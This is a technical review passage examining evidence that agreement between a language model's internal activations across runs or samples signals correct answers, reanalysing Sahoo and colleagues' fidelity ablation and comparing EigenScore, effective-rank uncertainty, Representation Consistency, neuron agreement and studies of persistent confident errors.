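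Sahoo and colleagues ran an ablation, removing each of fidelity's three components in turn to see what it contributed. According to their main text, removing stability gave the strongest correlation with correctness, and they suggested that stability may dilute the measure's predictive power. But all the correlations were negative, so a stronger one would make fidelity a better predictor of errors.

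The appendix does not bear out the claim that anything became stronger:

| Version | Average fidelity | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| All three components | 0.6415 | −0.3146 |
| Without stability | 0.7177 | −0.3146 |
| Without alignment | 0.6106 | −0.3144 |
| Without efficiency | 0.5995 | −0.3110 |

Removing stability left the correlation unchanged to four decimal places. This would happen if $S$ had the same value for every problem, because adding a constant to a score does not change its correlations.

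The averages make it possible to work out what the constant was. The main text says that each reduced version gives its two remaining components equal weights, but the four averages do not fit together on that assumption. They do if the original weights were rescaled to add up to one. The version without stability is then

$$\frac{0.35A + 0.30E}{0.65} = 0.7177, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.35A + 0.30E = 0.4665,$$

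and the average stability in the full version is

$$S = \frac{0.6415 - 0.4665}{0.35} = 0.500.$$

The remaining two rows give an average alignment of 0.699 and an average efficiency of 0.740, which add up to the same 0.4665. So every problem in the ablation very probably had a stability score of exactly 0.5. If so, the ablation cannot show whether stability helps or harms, because stability did not vary between problems.

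### What the stability scores may have been

A second table in the appendix also fits a constant score below the threshold. It sorts the 500 answers into 305 lucky guesses and 195 true negatives, with no stable answers. The appendix reports a silent failure rate of 0.0% and a "safety score" of 100.0% below the table, whereas the main text reports 44 silent failures and describes them as a material safety risk. Sahoo and colleagues do not mention the discrepancy. Part of the appendix's discussion cites a "61% lucky-guess rate", which comes from the version without stable answers, while the rate in the main text is 49.8%.

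The figures behind the main text are also peculiar. The average of $S$ over the 500 problems is 0.6000 and its standard deviation is 0.2000. If the 400 unstable answers all scored 0.5, an overall average of 0.6 requires all 100 stable ones to have scored 1.0, the highest possible score. The standard deviation would then be exactly 0.2, as reported.

This pattern suggests that $S$ took only two values. Two identical passes produce a score of 1.0. The 0.5 could be a default that the software assigned when it could not compare two passes, for instance because they differed in length. The paper uses 0.5 as a default for alignment when the expected number of steps is zero. If 0.5 was also a default here, the experiment recorded no partial agreement between activations, so the four outcomes cannot show whether partial agreement predicts correctness.

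That is an inference from summary figures, and some of the paper's results do not fit it. Sahoo and colleagues count an answer as faithful if its stability is at least 0.65 and its fidelity and efficiency are each at least 0.60. The share of answers that passed all three tests was 20%, the same as the share that passed the stability test alone. This match would be expected if stable answers all scored 1.0, because they would pass the other two tests automatically. But small changes to the thresholds would then have no effect, and the paper reports that the share of faithful answers ranges from 18% to 26% when the thresholds move by 0.05 in either direction. Some scores must therefore be close to the thresholds.

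The cosines of about 0.96 reported for individual passes are also hard to reconcile with the average $S$ of 0.60. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the variation in $S$ to differences between problems, not to instability within a problem. Such differences cannot explain the low average, because cosines near 0.96 on every problem would make all 500 answers stable. In the appendix, they interpret the same average as low stability between runs of the same query, which contradicts the explanation in the main text.

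Knowing why the two passes differed would help sort this out, but the paper does not explain it, even in its appendix. Two remarks suggest that the difference came from sampling tokens. One is that the same query may lead to different answers on different runs, and the other is that stability may penalize "beneficial stochastic exploration". However, $S$ is defined only over the input tokens, which sampling does not affect. The paper gives no temperature, dropout rate or noise level for the two passes. Its public code repository is the obvious place to look for the source of variation and for any default value of 0.5.

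### The other experiments

The rest of the study adds little evidence about stability. Asking the model to think step by step raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 68.5% and barely changed the measure of depth. This comparison must have used a number of problems other than 500, because 58.5% of 500 is not a whole number (200 problems would fit). The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also reached 61.0%, but the comparison of the two models includes no stability scores.

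Sahoo and colleagues also compared how the average length of the activations changes from layer to layer under different prompts. In about 20% of the ordinary runs, this profile had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of short worked solutions. They concluded that the model uses a variety of strategies. Because this comparison is between prompts, it does not measure how closely two runs with the same prompt agree.

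The test that adds noise to one layer at a time comes closest to testing the stability hypothesis. A layer's reported importance is the share of the original accuracy lost when noise is added there. Layer 6 scored 0.34, but the average for layers 6 to 9 was only 0.011, so noise in the other three layers must have improved accuracy by about 10% on average. The paper's formula sets improvements to zero, yet the results include negative values. With 50 problems, each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the accuracy by two percentage points. The paper gives only the accuracy at each layer and does not report whether initially wrong answers changed more often under noise. Liu and colleagues found that they did, using their own noise on the same benchmark.

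### Stated limits and later work

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model family on about 6% of GSM8K, and say that broader conclusions would require testing on the full benchmark and other reasoning tasks. They also say that measuring stability takes a lot of computation for large models because it requires repeated passes, and that their noise experiment shows only roughly which layers matter. They call for better measures whose continuous values correlate with performance. According to the contributions note, Sahoo alone designed the study, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the co-authors gave feedback.

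The preprint that Sahoo and colleagues posted in March 2026 appears to be the only version. The paper's page on the LIT Workshop site repeats the abstract with the same figures and shows no correction or reviews. Reviewers evidently commented on the paper, but their comments do not seem to be public. The workshop's *Call for papers* asked for submissions through OpenReview, a peer-review site, and the paper's note on contributions mentions responses to reviewers.

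No independent replication appears to have been published either. Shukla and colleagues plan to use GSM8K and a harder benchmark, MATH, but they will compare the written reasoning of several samples, not measure activations. Their proposed score multiplies its components, each raised to a power, so that strong agreement between samples cannot make up for invalid steps. They also warn that several samples may agree on the same misconception, so a high score does not guarantee a correct answer.

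## Comparing activations across many sampled answers

Researchers have tested activation agreement more thoroughly by sampling ten or more answers to each question and comparing their activations. With fixed weights, everything these methods detect comes from differences between the sampled texts. Comparing activations is therefore only worthwhile if it works better than the simpler method of comparing the answers directly.

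EigenScore and effective-rank uncertainty give each question a number meant to indicate whether the model's answer is right. Representation Consistency and neuron agreement pick one of the sampled answers.

### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, the best known of these measures. For each question, the procedure is as follows.

1. Sample $K$ answers. The main experiments use ten, at a temperature of 0.5.
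2. From each answer, take the activation at the last token in the middle layer of the model.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, and compute the dot product of every pair of vectors. The results form a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$.
4. Compute the score

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

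The determinant of $\Sigma$ is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. If two answers have nearly the same activation, the box is nearly flat and its volume is close to zero. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the logarithm finite when answers are identical. A high score means that the answers' activations are spread out, which is treated as a sign that the model is uncertain.

Two answers are enough to see how the score behaves. Suppose both vectors have length 1 after step 3, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. Then

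$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1 + c + \alpha, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1 - c + \alpha.$$

With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the scores published in *INSIDE*, this gives:

| Cosine | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.501 | 0.501 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.901 | 0.101 | −0.36 |
| 0.99 | 1.991 | 0.011 | −0.83 |
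| 1 | 2.001 | 0.001 | −1.35 |

Most of the drop in EigenScore happens when the vectors are already close. Moving from a cosine of 0 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.36, and moving from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by another 0.99. EigenScore therefore separates exact copies from close paraphrases much more sharply than an average cosine would. Unlike the cosine, it also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling both lengths at a cosine of 0.9 raises the score by 0.60, which is more than the 0.36 difference between cosines of 0 and 0.9.

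Chen, Liu and colleagues justify the formula by pointing out that the entropy of a normal distribution depends on the log-determinant of its covariance. The analogy is loose, because ten points in a space of about 4,000 dimensions give little information about a distribution, so the case for EigenScore depends on its results.

### EigenScore against word overlap

*INSIDE* tested EigenScore on four question-answering datasets. CoQA and SQuAD include a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory. Of the measures compared, the average word overlap between the ten answers is closest to plain answer agreement. The table gives the AUROC for word overlap and EigenScore, in that order.

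| Model | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.748 → 0.804 | 0.749 → 0.815 | 0.738 → 0.765 | 0.826 → 0.827 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.748 → 0.795 | 0.774 → 0.838 | 0.749 → 0.782 | 0.829 → 0.830 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.712 → 0.765 | 0.728 → 0.817 | 0.715 → 0.779 | 0.782 → 0.803 |

The gains range from 0.1 to 8.9 points. They are close to zero for the LLaMA models on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long. Liu and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for an activation-based measure on that dataset.

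Part of the gain comes from a separate technique, feature clipping, which is included in the table's scores for EigenScore but not for word overlap. During generation, clipping truncates values in the next-to-last layer that fall in the top or bottom 0.2% of those in a store of 3,000 token activations. This is meant to stop the model from confidently repeating one false answer. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804 and word overlap's from 0.748 to 0.766. With clipping for both, EigenScore's lead is 3.8 points instead of 5.6.

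In a published example from Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B was asked whom the United States won its independence from, and its sampled answers included Britain, Great Britain and England. The low word overlap between the answers triggered a false warning. EigenScore was −2.23, below its warning threshold of −1.74, so it gave no warning.

Other examples are less favorable to EigenScore. In one, the model was asked who said "have you no sense of decency", and it named Joseph Welch five times, Joseph McCarthy four times and Stalin once. In another, it was asked when Catholic churches stopped saying mass in Latin, and nine of its ten answers gave the year 1969, in several different phrasings. EigenScore was higher for the second question (−1.59) than for the first (−1.85), so differences in phrasing evidently changed the activations more than disagreement about the person did. Both classifications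 still happened to match the labels, since Welch is correct and the reference answer for the mass is 1967.

If all ten answers are identical, EigenScore adds nothing to a comparison of the texts. It was −2.63 both when the model correctly answered ten times that "electors" chose the Holy Roman Emperor and when it incorrectly but consistently named the Detroit Red Wings as the team with the most Stanley Cups.

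### The effect of answer length

EigenScore's lead also depends on how strictly the experimenter defines a correct answer. One common definition uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference and combines two proportions, the share of the answer's words that match and the share of the reference's words that match. On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, Chen, Liu and colleagues varied the ROUGE-L score that an answer needs in order to count as correct:

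| Required ROUGE-L | Word overlap | EigenScore | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.808 | 3.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 4.2 points |

They conclude that detection works better under a rigorous definition of correctness. A less favourable explanation is that strict requirements penalise long answers, so any measure that rises with length appears to detect errors. For example, if the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital is Paris", only one of the answer's four words matches, so ROUGE-L is 0.4. The answer is right but counts as wrong under the usual requirement of 0.5.

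*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, found that EigenScore rises with response length, with correlations of 0.826 and 0.894. A measure based on effective rank also correlated highly with length. Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently had ROUGE scores below 0.3, whether or not they were accurate. The paper suggests that supposedly sophisticated methods may mostly detect length.

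This would fit the near-zero gain on TriviaQA, where answers hardly vary in length, and the growing lead at stricter requirements. It does not prove that length explains the whole gain. A direct test would compare EigenScore with word overlap among answers of similar length, using human judgments of correctness. Until someone runs this test, it is hard to tell how much of the gains of five points or more on CoQA and SQuAD comes from answer length.

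EigenScore remains a standard baseline. *CHORD* (2026) includes it in a study of detectors that carry over from one model to another. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses it without feature clipping. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also includes it, and cites surveys that find limited progress in detection accuracy despite the many new methods.

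### Effective-rank uncertainty

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, start from the same activations but turn the spread into a kind of count. They sample $m_1$ answers and take the activation at the last token from $m_2$ layers of each. The resulting $m = m_1 m_2$ vectors become the columns of a matrix $A$. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ measure how far the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing by their sum gives proportions, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those proportions:

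$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and $m$ if they are all perpendicular and equally long. For two vectors of length 1, it falls from 2 at a cosine of 0 to 1.62 at 0.9, 1.28 at 0.99 and 1 at 1. Doubling the length of every vector doesn't change the effective rank, because the proportions stay the same.

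Wang, Wei and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers. Their examples only partly support this. For a question about which language became official in Canada in 1969, the answers "french", "Quebec" and "constitution" had an effective rank of 2.82, which is close to 3. For a question about whom the temple of Vesta honoured, the answers "Vesta" and "the goddess vesta" had an effective rank of 1.71, which is not close to 1, although they mean the same thing.

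The experiments sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1.0 and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.5. They also offer the most direct comparison with discrete semantic entropy, which measures agreement between answers. It uses a separate language model to group the answers by meaning, then computes the entropy of the group sizes. The table gives the average AUROC over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

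| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.747 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.775 |

Effective rank beat agreement in meaning by 0.2 to 0.7 points. EigenScore was ahead by 0.4 points on both Llama models and behind by 0.4 on Mistral. *INSIDE* reported a lead of six to nine points over semantic entropy on CoQA, but it copied the semantic entropy figures from another paper instead of running both methods together. The comparison by Wang, Wei and colleagues deserves more weight, although it does not include CoQA.

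These averages come without margins of error. With 1,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.015. Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, but differences of half a point may still be noise. On SQuAD, agreement in meaning scored higher for two of the three models. Effective rank's clearest practical advantage is speed. It took 9.5 seconds per question, almost all of it spent generating answers, compared with 11.7 seconds for semantic entropy.

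### Number of answers, temperature and layers

The sampling procedure affected results more than the formula did. Sampling 20 answers instead of 10 raised the average AUROC of effective rank by 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.2 for Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Llama-2-13B-chat. Most of these gains are larger than effective rank's lead over the other methods at 10 answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that EigenScore improved up to about 15 answers and then levelled off.

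Temperature had a larger effect. With Mistral-7B, effective rank scored 0.773 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.777 at 1.0, but only 0.677 at 0.1 and 0.644 at 2.0. At 0.1 the answers are nearly always the same, and at 2.0 they vary even when the model has learned the fact. A method that asks the model to judge its own answer did better at both of these temperatures, scoring 0.703 at 0.1 and 0.664 at 2.0.

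The choice of layers made little difference. The method can use several layers, but the main results use only the middle one. With ten answers, using the middle five layers instead changed the average AUROC by −0.4, +0.4 and less than 0.1 points for the three models. The last layer alone did about as well as the middle one. Experiments with probes also found only small gains from extra layers.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried to avoid repeated sampling by computing the effective rank of every three consecutive layers within one answer and averaging the results. The average was around 1.9 for nearly all answers, right or wrong, and the AUROC was about 0.57. Changes in activations between layers in a single run were therefore almost useless for detecting wrong answers, unlike differences between sampled answers.

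### Splitting the variance

To explain why several answers are needed, Wang, Wei and colleagues divide the variance of an activation $h_t$ at token $t$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric part is the variance in activations from sampling tokens with fixed weights $\theta$, averaged over all plausible weights. The epistemic part is the variance of the average activation across plausible weights.

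For example, suppose the activation is a single number and two sets of weights are equally plausible. The activation is 0 or 2 with the first set and 4 or 6 with the second, with equal probability in each case. The variance is 1 with either set, so the aleatoric part is 1. The two averages are 1 and 5, and their variance is 4, which is the epistemic part. The total is 5.

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that in a real language model the aleatoric part is much larger than the epistemic part. They estimate that the aleatoric part is at least the variance of the sampled token times the squared sensitivity of the activation to that token, and that the epistemic part is at most the spread of the plausible weights times the squared sensitivity of the activation to the weights. They then assume that activations are very sensitive to tokens and that the plausible weights lie close together, which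 makes the first bound large and the second small. They conclude that sampling noise hides the epistemic part within any single answer.

The argument does not explain why more samples would reveal that ignorance. In the example, someone with only the first set of weights could draw a million answers and still measure a variance of 1. Repeated sampling from one model estimates the aleatoric part for that model but not the epistemic part. Wang, Wei and colleagues call the analysis heuristic and mention that the weights are fixed in practice.

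Variation between sampled answers can still correlate with ignorance, but the evidence for this is the AUROCs, and the decomposition adds little to it.

### Scoring an answer and choosing an answer

AUROC compares answers to different questions. Representation Consistency and neuron agreement instead choose the best of several candidate answers to the same question, and their success is measured by how often the chosen answer is correct.

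A method can be excellent at choosing among candidate answers but useless for scoring them. In the invented example below, the software chooses the candidate with the highest agreement score.

| Question | Correct candidate | Wrong candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | correct |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | correct |
| C | none | 0.95, 0.90 | wrong |

The software picks the correct answer whenever there is one, so no selection rule could do better. But of the three answers it picks, the only wrong one has the highest score, so the AUROC for these answers is 0, and anyone using the score to decide which to trust would trust the wrong one first.

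A score can be good at choosing among answers to the same question but poor at predicting errors across questions, because choosing depends only on differences within a question. If a question's topic or wording raises the similarity of all its candidates equally, their order stays the same, but their scores shift relative to those of other questions. Conversely, EigenScore can't pick an answer, however well it predicts errors, because it gives one number for the whole set.

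The stability hypothesis is about scoring. A method that improves selection gives the hypothesis some indirect support, but does not show that stable answers are right more often than unstable answers to other questions.

### Representation Consistency

A common way to choose among sampled answers is self-consistency, a majority vote that returns the most frequent answer. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, add activations to the vote. They sort the responses to a question by their final answer and give each answer $a$ the value

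$$V_a = \lambda \cdot \text{consistency}_a + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{frequency}_a .$$

Frequency is the share of responses that reach a given answer. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the activations of those responses, taken from one layer at the position just before the answer. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the method is a majority vote.

Suppose that seven of 12 responses choose option A, with an average cosine of 0.70, and five choose option B, with an average cosine of 0.95. The majority vote returns A. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the values are

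$$V_A = 0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{7}{12} = 0.642, \qquad V_B = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{5}{12} = 0.683,$$

so Representation Consistency returns B. The choice changes from A to B at $\lambda = 0.4$.

The result depends on how similar unrelated activations are at baseline. If a high baseline compressed the two cosines to 0.97 and 0.99, B would win only with $\lambda$ above 0.89. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a difference of 0.02 between cosines could only break ties.

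Answers that occur only once are also a problem, because an average over pairs is undefined for a single response. Jiang and colleagues note that with $\lambda = 1$ the method would always choose such an answer, which implies that they give it the maximum consistency. With $\lambda = 0.73$, a single response out of 12 would then have a value of 0.75, higher than the 0.74 for seven responses with an average cosine of 0.80.

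Jiang and colleagues tested four open models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, medicine, exam subjects and the continuation of everyday scenes. They generated six or 12 responses per question at a temperature of 0.7. The responses came from between one and 12 differently worded prompts, so they could vary with the wording of the instructions as well as with the sampled tokens.

They compared two versions of the method. One uses the raw activations, and the other first converts them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation by a small number of active features out of many thousands. As a control, they replaced the activations with a separate language model's estimates of how strongly each response implies the others. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote and the change in percentage points for each alternative.

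| Model | Majority vote | Text comparison | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9% | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.7% | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.6% | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.3% | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

The gain over plain answer agreement was 0.8 to 1.8 points. It applies only to questions on which the responses disagreed, because all the methods return the same answer to the rest. Llama-3.1-8B's responses disagreed on about 45% of the questions on average, so a gain of 1.84 points amounts to roughly 0.8 points over the whole test. The advantage of using activations over the control that reads the text was 0.05 to 0.8 points.

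These gains also required labelled data. Jiang and colleagues used half of the questions to tune $\lambda$ and the layer, and the best values of $\lambda$ differed between models and datasets. In some configurations the method did worse than the majority vote, and they attribute this to overfitting on the tuning half. Part of the improvement may also come from ties, which their majority vote settles by taking the last answer. Almost any informative tie-breaker would do better than that. Consistent with this, the gains were larger with six responses than with 12. A comparison with a vote that broke ties by token probability would show how much the activations add beyond what another informative tie-breaker provides.

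The method is based on the idea that similar activations reflect coherent reasoning. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took questions on which the responses split almost evenly between two answers and asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, which side reasoned more coherently. With sparse features, DeepSeek-R1 chose the side with the more consistent activations in 82% to 99% of cases. With raw activations, it did so in 45% to 73% of cases, and the figure was below 50% in five of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

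The two versions still improved accuracy by similar amounts, so the usefulness of raw similarity does not seem to come from coherent reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1 judged it. This counts against Sahoo and colleagues' premise that agreement between raw activations is a sign of faithful reasoning.

### Neuron agreement

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, compare which MLP units are active instead of comparing whole vectors. For each generated token, they calculate how much every unit, or neuron, contributed to that token's score, and keep roughly the 500 largest contributions across all layers. The active set $N_i$ of answer $i$ contains every neuron that passed this test for at least one token. The agreement between two answers is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

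$$S_{ij} = \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}.$$

Suppose three answers have the active sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 5, 6}. The overlap is 3/4 between the first and second answers, 1/5 between the first and third, and 1/6 between the second and third. Each answer's total overlap with the other two is therefore 0.95, 0.92 and 0.37, so a rule that picks the answer with the greatest total picks the first.

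The paper tests that rule and two variants. One adds up only the overlaps with an answer's nearest neighbours, and the other picks the center of the largest cluster. A fourth rule does not use agreement and picks the answer with the fewest active neurons. It is based on the observation that correct solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model switches strategy more often in failed attempts and so uses more of the network.

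The experiments sampled 64 answers per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the four rules, for a majority vote and for an answer picked at random. The AIME figures cover 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Test | Random | Majority vote | Nearest neighbours | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
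| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA | 66.3 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | AIME | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 58.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME | 51.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GPQA | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Across all four rules, neuron-based selection beat majority voting in one of 24 comparisons, tied in five and lost in 18, although according to the abstract neuron agreement matches majority voting. Some losses were small, but with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME the nearest-neighbour rule was nearly 12 points behind.

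Agreement between neurons would plausibly at best approximate a vote among the sampled answers, because solutions that reach the same answer by similar steps contain similar text and activate similar neurons. The largest cluster will therefore often belong to the most common answer.

The method's main attraction is that it can also be used where counting identical answers fails, as in programming, where two correct programs can look completely different. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that neuron agreement consistently beats the average answer on three programming benchmarks. In their own table, however, the chosen program was better than the average in 18 of 36 comparisons (four rules, three models and three benchmarks) and worse in the other 18. The fewest-neurons rule did worst, beating the average in only two of its nine comparisons.

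Results from early stopping are more encouraging. Here the model writes the first 32 tokens of 64 answers, the software picks one beginning, and the model completes only that one. On AIME, all four rules beat a random answer with all three models, by 3 to 10 points. Since every beginning has the same length, the advantage cannot come from a preference for short answers. On GPQA, the results are mixed, and no rule beats a random answer with R1-Qwen3-8B.

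Chen, Wang and colleagues say early stopping saves up to 99% of tokens relative to writing all 64 answers in full, but picking an answer at random requires writing only one. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on AIME, 64 full answers to every problem took 55.2 million tokens, or about 0.9 million for one answer per problem. Early stopping took 1.2 to 1.3 million, about 40% to 50% more than a single answer. It was moderately more accurate than a single answer, but its best accuracy of 81.7% was five points below the majority vote.

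The paper provides little evidence on how well the method scores answers. Its plots for selected AIME problems show correct solutions near the center of clusters and wrong ones toward the edges, but it reports no AUROC for whether a chosen answer is right. If all 64 sampled solutions were wrong, the selection rules would still return the one at the center.

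## Why stable activations can accompany wrong answers

Sampled answers to one question can have very similar activations and still all be wrong. To conclude from such agreement that an answer is right, a user has to make four assumptions:

- The source of variation affects the part of the computation where the model lacks knowledge.
- A lack of knowledge there makes the activations differ more between runs.
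- Wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge, not from falsehoods that the model reproduces as reliably as facts.
- Correct answers always come about in much the same way, so their activations agree.

### Variation that misses the uncertainty

Some disturbances do not affect the uncertain part of a computation. For example, sampling different tokens does not change the activations at the prompt positions. Other disturbances change the activations substantially for reasons that may have little to do with what the model knows.

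Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, measured large changes in activations after small changes in wording. Their study therefore concerns robustness to rewording, not agreement between runs on identical text. They reworded 96 questions without altering the meaning, by making them ruder or more polite, adding stray spaces, punctuation or capitals, or changing their length or grammatical form. They computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations for the original and reworded prompts at each layer, then averaged over the layers. The models used greedy decoding.

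The table gives the root mean square, over the rewordings, of the drop in that cosine and the loss of word overlap between the answers. The cosine drop is twice the published score, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An overlap loss of 1 would mean the answers share no words.

| Model | Drop in cosine | Loss of word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.13 | 0.52 |
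| Gemma-2B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation between the columns is −0.05, so models whose activations moved more did not tend to change their answers more. Eight models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and comparing models cannot show which questions are unstable within one model. The score also does not take correct answers into account. Still, the figures give some reason not to assume that a large change in activations reflects uncertainty about the answer.

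### Ignorance and the internal state

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support for the assumption that ignorance makes a model's internal state less stable, in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They asked 21 open models whether statements were true, false or neither, then asked again after giving them 100 other statements. In one condition, these statements came from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. In another, they used invented names, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.

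Dies and colleagues counted the true statements that a model first labelled true but later did not. The invented names generally caused more of these reversals than the fiction did, often for more than half of the statements first labelled true. A classifier trained on activations also tended to reverse more judgments when the researchers relabelled the invented statements as true, but the pattern was clearer in the models' answers.

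However, the experiment varied the familiarity of the added material and tested the same facts in both conditions. The reversed statements often involved ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts. This result is more relevant and fits the assumption, but it comes from an exploratory analysis in which another language model described the themes. The study also changed the context or the classifier's labels, so it did not compare repeated runs on the same input.

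Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, looked for signs of uncertainty within a single forward pass. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and treated wrong answers as uncertain. They tracked the probability of the chosen answer across layers with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction at each layer. The probability rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but ended up lower for wrong ones. They concluded that the layers at which a model settles on its answer are largely independent of uncertainty.

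Their table is less one-sided than this conclusion. It reports the correlation between errors and the depth at which the top answer stops changing, for 85 combinations of model and test. Wrong answers tended to settle later in 81 of them, and the correlation was above 0.3 in 27. (According to the text, 80% of the correlations are below 0.3, but in the table it is 68%.) If half the answers are wrong and the depths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, which is modest but not negligible.

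Kim and colleagues used a single pass, which cannot show how much activations vary between runs, so their result is only indirect evidence against the stability hypothesis. Their average over wrong answers also combines guesses with confident errors, so a difference that exists only for guesses would be hard to see.

### Errors that survive resampling

A model can return the same wrong answer on most runs, which contradicts the assumption that errors come from ignorance and that ignorance shows up as variation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such persistent errors in *The Alignment Paradox*, using 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

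They then sampled ten new answers, at a temperature of 0.7, to each question that the models had confidently answered wrong. Mistral-7B-Instruct repeated 68.4% of its errors and Qwen3-8B repeated 72.3%. The table also gives the AUROC of self-consistency, measured here as agreement among the ten samples, for distinguishing confident errors from equally confident correct answers.

| Temperature | Mistral: errors recurring | Mistral: AUROC | Qwen: errors recurring | Qwen: AUROC |
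|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 0.512 | 96.1% | 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 0.528 | 86.8% | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 0.535 | 72.3% | 0.516 |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 49.5% | 0.525 |

More variation made the errors less persistent but hardly helped to identify them, presumably because the correct answers varied more as well.

The 68.4% figure applies only to confident errors, which made up 11% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen3-8B's. The paper calls the 68.4% a share of errors in one place and a share of generated answers in another. Some of the tested errors may have been selected for persistence, since Huang and colleagues describe the confident errors in a related analysis as already verified over at least five samplings.

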